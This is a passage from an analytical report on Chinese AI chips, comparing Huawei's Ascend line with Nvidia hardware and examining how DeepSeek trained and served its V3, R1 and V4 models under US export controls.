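Patel and colleagues forecast about as much Chinese HBM as Epoch AI did, or somewhat more. The chip totals differ mainly because Huawei put LPDDR-like memory in half of its 2026 chips. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei partly avoided the problem by designing the 950PR for prefill (reading the prompt), which depends less on memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million figure therefore includes chips with quite different uses.

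The press reports that seem to support Epoch AI are not independent checks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and 中财网's summary repeats the target of about 750,000 950PRs. Both figures are plans, and Epoch AI used the second as an input.

### The Ascend 950 compared with the H100 and B300

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies and arithmetic speed. The B300 is Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip.

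| | 950PR | 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second, trillions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | About 4,500 |
| 4-bit operations a second, trillions | 2,000 | 2,000 | Not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 144 (96 in a smaller version) | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's chip with 8-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

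Huawei compares more favourably on memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a chip must read all of them to generate each token for a single user. This would take the 950DT about 18 milliseconds, the H100 21 and the B300 9. The 950PR would need 44, which is why Huawei sells it for other work.

Price narrows the gap further. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and roughly $40,000 for a B300, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. At $30,000, it would offer a third less bandwidth per dollar. US export policy also makes it very hard for a Chinese company to buy a B300 legally.

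### Linking 384 chips, and the cost

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks so that they can work on one model almost as a single machine. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. In peak computing power, CloudMatrix equals about 300 H100s, and an NVL72 with Blackwell B200 chips equals about 165. Huawei gets nearly twice the computing power from more than five times as many chips. It therefore needs about three times as many chips for the same computing power, and all of them have to be bought, housed, powered and cooled.

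Huawei's chips are also harder to connect. Copper cables are cheap and reliable but work only over short distances. Nvidia can use copper inside its single rack, while Huawei needs optical links between racks. The modules that turn electrical signals into light and back use power and sometimes fail. Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes a second to the rest of the system, compared with 900 for a Blackwell chip in an NVL72.

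Huawei's next design, the Ascend 960 system due in the second half of 2027, uses 5,500 new optical units in place of 48,000 conventional modules. 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026) reports that this will cut the optics' power use by more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as 780 H100s use at full power.

The chips in the larger systems also can't all communicate at full speed at once, as CloudMatrix's 384 chips can. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 and eight pods in the full system. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei quotes 1 terabyte a second in each direction for each chip, but this is the speed of the chip's connection to the network, and data may travel between chips more slowly.

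Such a system can still work well if software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Mixture-of-experts models suit this approach because operators can spread their parts over many chips and send each token to only a few of them. Huawei has not published measurements of how fast data moves across a full system.

Xu claimed that the Atlas 950, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system planned for late 2026, which has 72 Rubin chips. By Huawei's own figures, then, one Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of one Ascend 950.

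华尔街见闻 also reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 systems by September 2026. They can't all be as large as the 1,024-chip system Huawei exhibited in July, because a thousand of those would use almost as many Ascend 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year.

### The roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to release a new generation of AI chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. At its September 2026 conference, it brought the launch of the 960DT forward by three quarters. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates for both versions of the 960.

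| Chip | Planned launch | 4-bit operations a second, trillions | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 4,000 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 4,000 | Not announced |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 8,000 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | About 16,000 if it doubles again | Not announced |
| 990 | 2030 | Not announced | Not announced |

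The earlier date reduces Nvidia's expected lead per chip. Using the old schedule, Epoch AI expected that lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, when Rubin would still face the Ascend 950. Against the 960DT, Rubin's lead would be about nine times. But the 960DT's launch may not bring volume production, since it is due only months after the 950DT, which was itself short of capacity. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up.

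The 970 is supposed to have four times the computing power of the 950, but SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so better manufacturing will provide little of the gain. If nothing else changed, Huawei would need 3.3 times as much silicon in each package, or between six and seven dies of 400 mm² instead of two. A packaging failure would then waste more good dies and memory.

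Memory should become less of a bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In the model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing power. In 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM, but it gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte because its chips improve faster than Huawei's, so the overall gap is still about 100 times. Huawei's output that year would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 1% of Nvidia's output measured by computing power and about 3% measured by memory bandwidth.

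More smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

Epoch AI considered a deliberately optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is up to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

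### Stacked logic

Huawei's main idea for the years after 2030 is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit almost twice as many into the same footprint. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across a die, which saves time and power. Huawei wants to use stacking to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

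The layers need far denser connections than the solder bumps in most HBM allow. Hybrid bonding provides these by joining copper pads on the two surfaces directly. Chinese companies have useful experience with it, since the memory maker YMTC already uses it. As of mid-2026, export controls did not cover the main bonding machines. The US defence bill of December 2026 would extend the controls to advanced bonding equipment.

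Huawei is stacking phone processors first. It reports that its first partly stacked Kirin processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. The power and speed gains come from different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

Large AI chips will be much harder to stack. If 70% of the Kirin dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing them first, about half of the two-layer stacks will have two good dies. With 800 mm² dies and the same defect density, only 12% of the dies and about 1% of the stacks would work. With dies the size of the Ascend 950's, about 12% of the stacks would work. Huawei could test the dies and bond only good ones, but it would have to place each one separately and very precisely. AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 watts for a phone processor,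 and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process. Stacking may therefore improve Huawei's chips without giving the company an advantage over Nvidia.

### Cambricon and other Chinese designers

Cambricon competes with Huawei for wafers and memory. Its chips are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance. But its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

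Epoch AI's model gives a rough limit on how many chips Huawei's Chinese competitors can make with domestic HBM. It assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT makes. The rest of CXMT's output would be enough for Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others to make about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the smaller 950DT. They can make more with stockpiled or smuggled memory, or with ordinary DRAM. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls to 65% by 2028 in the model, so its competitors should get a larger share of a larger supply.

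### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. This figure refers to new legal sales. Chinese companies still use the Nvidia chips they bought earlier, and some rent or smuggle newer ones. Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by late February 2026.

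Huawei can therefore outsell Nvidia in China without matching its chips or its output, because governments on both sides have kept most of Nvidia's products out. A better test of Ascend chips would be whether Chinese buyers still chose them when they could freely buy Nvidia's. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so Nvidia would need to sell only 880,000 H200s to match all the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

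## How DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained on restricted Nvidia chips

DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the two models that made it famous. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both, but people still cite the low reported cost of V3 and R1 in arguments about whether the export controls work.

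### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months, using 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. CTV News reported that DeepSeek first published the cost of R1's extra training in a September 2025 *Nature* article.

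| Model and stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: main training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
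| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so $5.6 million is an estimate of what another company would have paid to rent the same chips for the final training run. It leaves out salaries and, according to the technical report, earlier research and trial runs. Latent attention, one of V3's main techniques, took a dedicated team months to get working. V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours in the table are too few to include that model's training.

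The training cost also excludes the price of the hardware. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. If that paid for about 50,000 chips, each chip cost roughly $32,000, including its share of the server, and the 2,048 chips used for V3 cost about $66 million. DeepSeek could use them again after the run, so rent is a fair measure of what one run costs, though not of what a new competitor would have to spend.

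Much of the excitement about V3 came from comparing the cost of its final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model from 2024, in the tens of millions of dollars. By that estimate, V3 was several times cheaper to train, not hundreds of times.

### How R1's extra training worked

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 were right, for example, each right answer would score 1.7 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one 0.6 below.

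Comparing answers within a group takes less memory and computation than the usual method, which trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 with additional examples and rewards.

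This training needed far fewer tokens than pre-training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Even if they averaged 10,000 tokens each, that would be 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the number in V3's pre-training. But this training used almost 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training, because the model has to generate its answers one token at a time.

Patel and colleagues suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had withheld the amount of computing used for R1 because it would reveal how many chips the company had. The figures published later don't support this, since R1's training used 512 H800s, a quarter of V3's cluster. But those figures exclude preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100s.

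R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of late 2024. It scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, slightly above o1's 79.2%, but trailed o1 on difficult science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China.

### Checking V3's cost against the chips' speed

Some experts thought DeepSeek's claims were exaggerated or false, Fortune (2025) reported. One way to test them is to ask whether 2,048 H800s could have done the work in the stated time. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For pre-training alone:

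- Computation needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds
- Computation possible at peak speed: 9.6 × 10⁹ × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- Utilization: 3.3 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 35%

The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the total at about 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion. That figure gives a utilization of 39%, close to the 38.9% the engineers measured on the cluster. At their measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the reported chip-hours almost exactly.

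A utilization of 35% to 39% is ordinary for a large training run, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to train V3. The figure also overstates how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips, because V3 did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak speed, utilization was below 20%.

The calculation shows the claim is plausible but can't prove it. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and chip-hours the training used.

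### How each technique saved scarce hardware

V3's cost was low mainly because the model needed less computation. The figures below, from Zhao and colleagues, compare V3 with two dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training operations per token | Key-value cache (working data) per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 kilobytes |
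| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 kilobytes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 kilobytes |

V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed to process each token. Most of the model's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. Using all 671 billion parameters for each token would take about 18 times as much arithmetic.

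But the experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too much work to a few of them, the chips holding those experts fall behind while the rest wait. During training, DeepSeek continually adjusted the router to make it less likely to pick overloaded experts and more likely to pick underused ones. This balanced the load without the usual penalty in the training objective, which can make the model worse.

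V3's latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token, where a standard model stores separate data for each of its many attention heads, which look for different relationships between tokens. V3 can recover what each head needs from that vector. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache of this data takes up 9 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B's takes up 66, most of an H800's 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving matters most in inference, but it also helps in training a reasoning model, which has to generate millions of long answers.

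Numbers in 8-bit floating point (FP8) take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and the chip can multiply them twice as fast. But FP8 covers a narrow range. If one value in a large table is far bigger than the others, scaling the table to fit that value pushes the rest towards zero and loses detail. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value affected only the numbers in its group.

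The H800 also rounds too heavily when it adds FP8 products. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. To fix this, the engineers moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms, and they kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Patel and colleagues note that leading American labs were already training with FP8, so DeepSeek was unusual mainly in publishing a large model trained this way.

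The H800's links carry 400 gigabytes a second within a server, compared with the H100's 900. DeepSeek made up for this by scheduling communication and computation to overlap. A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of communication because each token has to be sent to its experts and back. In V3's case, this took about as long as the computation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

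DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into small pieces so that the data for one batch can travel while the chip computes another. If computing and sending each take one second, doing both at once takes one second instead of two. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once per server, then reaches individual chips over the faster links inside.

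These methods did not fully make up for the slow links. DeepSeek's engineers set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 computing units to manage communication and wrote low-level code to do this. A company with H100s could have used more of each chip for the model and spent less engineering time on the links.

### The stock market reaction in January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US history and more than twice the previous record, according to The Edge Singapore. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5% (Choe, 2025, *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*).

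The fall was concentrated in companies that were profiting from AI construction. Vistra, an electricity producer, fell 28.3%, the most in the S&P 500, but Choe counted 351 companies in the index whose shares rose. Investors seemed to fear that if good models needed so little hardware, AI companies would buy fewer chips and less power. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, and R1's success drew attention to it.

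Demand for Nvidia's chips did not fall, despite fears that it would. Within days, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models were raising prices for H100s and H200s, because cheaper AI attracts more use. Shortages of memory and packaging, rather than weak demand, limited Nvidia's production in 2025.

### How many Nvidia chips DeepSeek had

The V3 cluster was only part of DeepSeek's hardware. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 for his investment company, High-Flyer. High-Flyer is well known to have had 10,000 A100s. In the best-known estimate of the total, SemiAnalysis put the number of newer Hopper-generation chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had access to at about 50,000.

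| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate, January 2025 | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | DeepSeek has acknowledged them and used some for R1's early experiments |
| H800 | About 10,000 | DeepSeek's papers describe a cluster of 2,048 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | None from DeepSeek; US officials suspected it had some |
| H20 | The rest of the 50,000, about 30,000, with more on order | None in DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 |

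SemiAnalysis did not publish the evidence behind these numbers. Its founder, Dylan Patel, had given 50,000 Hopper chips as a best guess before R1's release, so repeated mentions of the figure are not independent estimates. The H100s matter most for the argument about export controls, because Nvidia has needed a licence to sell them to China since October 2022. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s used for R1 were delivered before the restrictions took effect.

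A larger total would not contradict DeepSeek's account of V3. Companies rarely use all their chips for one training run, and High-Flyer and DeepSeek also needed chips for trading, research and serving users. But DeepSeek could then have spent far more on experiments than the $5.6 million for V3's final run. In a year, 10,000 H800s could repeat V3's full training about 31 times.

### What the models show about the export controls

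In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had helped China by giving its companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang has an interest in this conclusion, but some independent evidence supports part of it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them with less hardware. The timing fits Huang's argument but does not prove that the controls caused the shift.

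Even if the controls made DeepSeek more efficient, they may still have held it back. With more chips, it could have used the same methods to train a larger model or run more experiments. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed half of that gap to weaker model designs and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data.

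DeepSeek's engineers described the same limit in a technical paper, which supports Liang's complaint about the bans even though he might have had political reasons to make it. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they designed a network for V3 that could connect 16,384 chips, but that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

Others argued that V3 came too early to test the controls. Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's large supply of chips to the delay before restrictions took effect. The 2022 rule had left the H800 on sale, and the 2023 rule did not affect chips already delivered. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was weak, since DeepSeek could work around slow links with better software. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed, which later models such as V4 test better. But the controls were already having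 some effect when DeepSeek trained V3. Liang had complained about the chip bans in July 2024, and the engineers cited regulation in their 2025 paper as a reason the cluster was small.

Another argument is that efficient methods help every lab, and that labs with more chips gain more in absolute terms. DeepSeek published its techniques, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any improvement almost immediately. If two labs have 2,000 and 20,000 chips and both halve the computation they need, the larger lab can still do ten times as much. Efficiency was also improving everywhere, and Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by three quarters each year. At that rate, it would have more than halved in the seven months between OpenAI's GPT-4o and V3, which performed about as well.

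This argument is strongest if the concern is who has the best model. If the concern is that China might reach a particular dangerous capability, cheaper training helps it do so with the chips it has, even if American labs get there first. The techniques also help some labs more than others. DualPipe helped DeepSeek more than it would help a lab with faster links between chips, while mixture-of-experts designs and latent attention save resources on almost any chip.

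Better hardware could also make DeepSeek's own model faster for users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on H800s, spreading the models' experts over many servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user with the network connections DeepSeek used between servers. With the much faster links of Nvidia's NVL72, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

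## What Chinese chips have done for DeepSeek-V4 and other models

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips. By December 2026 it was serving newer models to many users on Huawei's Ascend chips, and other Chinese developers had used Chinese chips for post-training and pre-training. It is much less clear whether DeepSeek has pre-trained a major model on Chinese chips.

### The failed training run of 2025

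After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials encouraged it to train the model's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May. Industry insiders said Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links between chips and weaker software.

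Unstable chips disrupt training more than inference. In training, thousands of chips work on a single copy of the model and exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stop them all. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 fails once in 1,000 days on average, the cluster has about ten failures a day. In inference, each group of chips serves its own users, and the operator can send requests to another group when one fails.

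### Whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) says Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had also used the chips for some of the training. *The Co-Design*, in the newsletter China AI Dispatch, went further, claiming that V4 "was built for" Huawei's chip and that the move away from Nvidia had begun.

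DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives little evidence that V4's pre-training depended on Ascend chips. It lists the number of tokens, batch sizes and learning rates used in pre-training, but not the chips or chip-hours, which DeepSeek published for V3. The report does mention testing, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, a method that lets chips compute with some experts while they send tokens to others. The method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast when a model wrote practice answers in small batches during post-training.

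Other details make pre-training on Nvidia chips likely but do not prove it. DeepSeek's engineers checked their kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip) against versions written by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. They also describe making training repeatable by giving each "SM", Nvidia's name for a computing unit on its chips, its own memory for partial sums.

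DeepSeek also had enough Nvidia chips to train V4-Pro. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. If DeepSeek had the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 and used them as efficiently as it had for V3, the run would have taken about 32 days.

Reuters could still be right that Huawei's chips were used for "some" of the training. Cunningham notes that "training" covers post-training and the creation of training examples as well as pre-training, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

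### Running V4 for users

The evidence for inference is much stronger. Hours after V4's release, Huawei said in a livestream that its Ascend 950PR and 950DT already supported the model, as Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, confirmed that V4 worked well on Ascend from the first day and found that DeepSeek had served part of its paid interface on Huawei chips since then. Only Nvidia's software could run V3 and R1 properly on the day they were released.

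V4's design suits chips with limited memory because it shrinks the key-value cache. Some layers merge the data for every four tokens into one entry, and V4-Pro then reads only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and read all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, used. These savings help on any chip, so they are weak evidence that DeepSeek designed V4 mainly for Huawei chips.

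V4 also needs only modest bandwidth between chips. DeepSeek calculated that each gigabyte a second of bandwidth can support about 6.1 trillion operations a second in V4-Pro's expert layers. An Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, would therefore need about 163 gigabytes a second. Huawei quotes 2 terabytes a second in total, or 1 in each direction, so the links should rarely slow the chip unless traffic is congested.

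DeepSeek had too few of the chips at first, and it warned customers in April that V4 would have limited throughput until Huawei shipped 950PR systems in volume in the second half of the year. Older chips can run the smaller model, though. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide to vLLM's open-source serving software, shows that an 8-bit version fits on one server with eight 64-gigabyte Ascend chips.

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Along with the code, DeepSeek released figures from two hours of its own service, in which a typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

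Those figures depend heavily on caching. The average request contained about 98,440 tokens, but the system had already processed 97.2% of them, such as earlier parts of the same conversation, leaving only about 2,760 new tokens. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each 950DT can process 26,030 new tokens a second at full load, so one chip could process the new part of an average request in about a tenth of a second. Without the cache, the whole request would take almost four seconds.

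DeepSeek's data also allow a comparison with another chip, unnamed in the Chinese summaries. It is probably a Blackwell chip, since DeepInfer also supports those.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of the other chip |
|---|---|
| Speed for one user when few are connected | 94% |
| Throughput when reading prompts (prefill) | 33% |
| Throughput when writing answers (decode) | 42% |
| Revenue per chip-hour | 37% |

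The first three figures come from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). The 950DT generated 332 tokens a second for one user, or one every three milliseconds. Fixed delays, such as the time taken to send messages between chips, probably account for much of that time, so a faster chip gains little. With many users, the chips have more arithmetic to do at each step, and the gap widens, from 7% with 8 users to 64% with 256, according to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

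At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour and the chip it was compared with earned 318.1, because the 950DT produced fewer tokens to sell. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) mistakes the lower figure for a cost advantage. The 950DT would be cheaper per token if it cost less than 37% as much to buy and run. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, it costs half as much as Nvidia's B300, so if the comparison was with a B300, DeepSeek paid about 35% more in chip cost for each token. That may still be worthwhile for a company that cannot legally buy B300s.

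Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, reports a better result. It served its M4 model on the 950DT at 1,589 tokens a second per chip, which it says matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). M4 moves its key-value cache onto solid-state drives to save scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But a model that needs less work per token can reach the same speed on a slower chip, so the result may be due more to M4's design than to the 950DT. A fair test would run the same model on both chips.

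### Whether 16,000 Huawei chips equal 4,000 from Nvidia

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript soon spread online. In it, Liang says DeepSeek has an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round, which suggests the transcript is broadly genuine.

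The ratio of four to one is reasonable for inference but too favourable to Huawei for training. Cunningham modelled how much better a GB300 performs than an Ascend chip at different tasks:

| Comparison | GB300's advantage per chip |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 times |
| Arithmetic in equivalent number formats | About 5 times |
| Inference, against a 950DT | 2.9 to 3.3 times |
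| Training, against a 910C or 950DT | 8 to 10 times |

DeepSeek's December data supports the inference estimate. If the other chip in that data was a Blackwell, its advantage was about 3 times in prefill and 2.4 times in decode. Cunningham also estimated that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, so the main cost of using Huawei's chips for inference is buying and housing more of them.

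Inference needs both memory and arithmetic, so Nvidia's advantage there falls between the two ratios. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, where Nvidia's advantage is larger, at about five to one. Lower utilization and more downtime on Huawei clusters would widen it further. Suppose an Nvidia cluster uses 40% of its peak speed and loses 10% of its time to failures and restarts, while a Huawei cluster uses 30% and loses 35%. Nvidia's advantage per chip grows from 5 to 5 × (0.40 ÷ 0.30) × (0.90 ÷ 0.65), or about 9. Liang's 16,000 chips would then be worth fewer than 2,000 of Nvidia's for training a large model.

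Cunningham estimated that the allocation of 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they mostly ran V4-Pro. Demand from DeepSeek's paying customers was roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. Most of that demand was for V4-Flash, so the chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid traffic with some capacity left for post-training.

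### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend chips

Some post-training closely resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the time goes to generating answers, and separate groups of chips can each run their own copy of the model. Updating the model is harder because the chips must calculate a change to every parameter and keep their copies synchronized.

A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has done this with V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses Ascend 910C chips. Its paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes full-parameter training, which adjusts all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of adding a small trainable part. With the published open-source recipe, the chips reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67%. The team raised this to 34.22%, so the same work needed about a third as many chip-hours.

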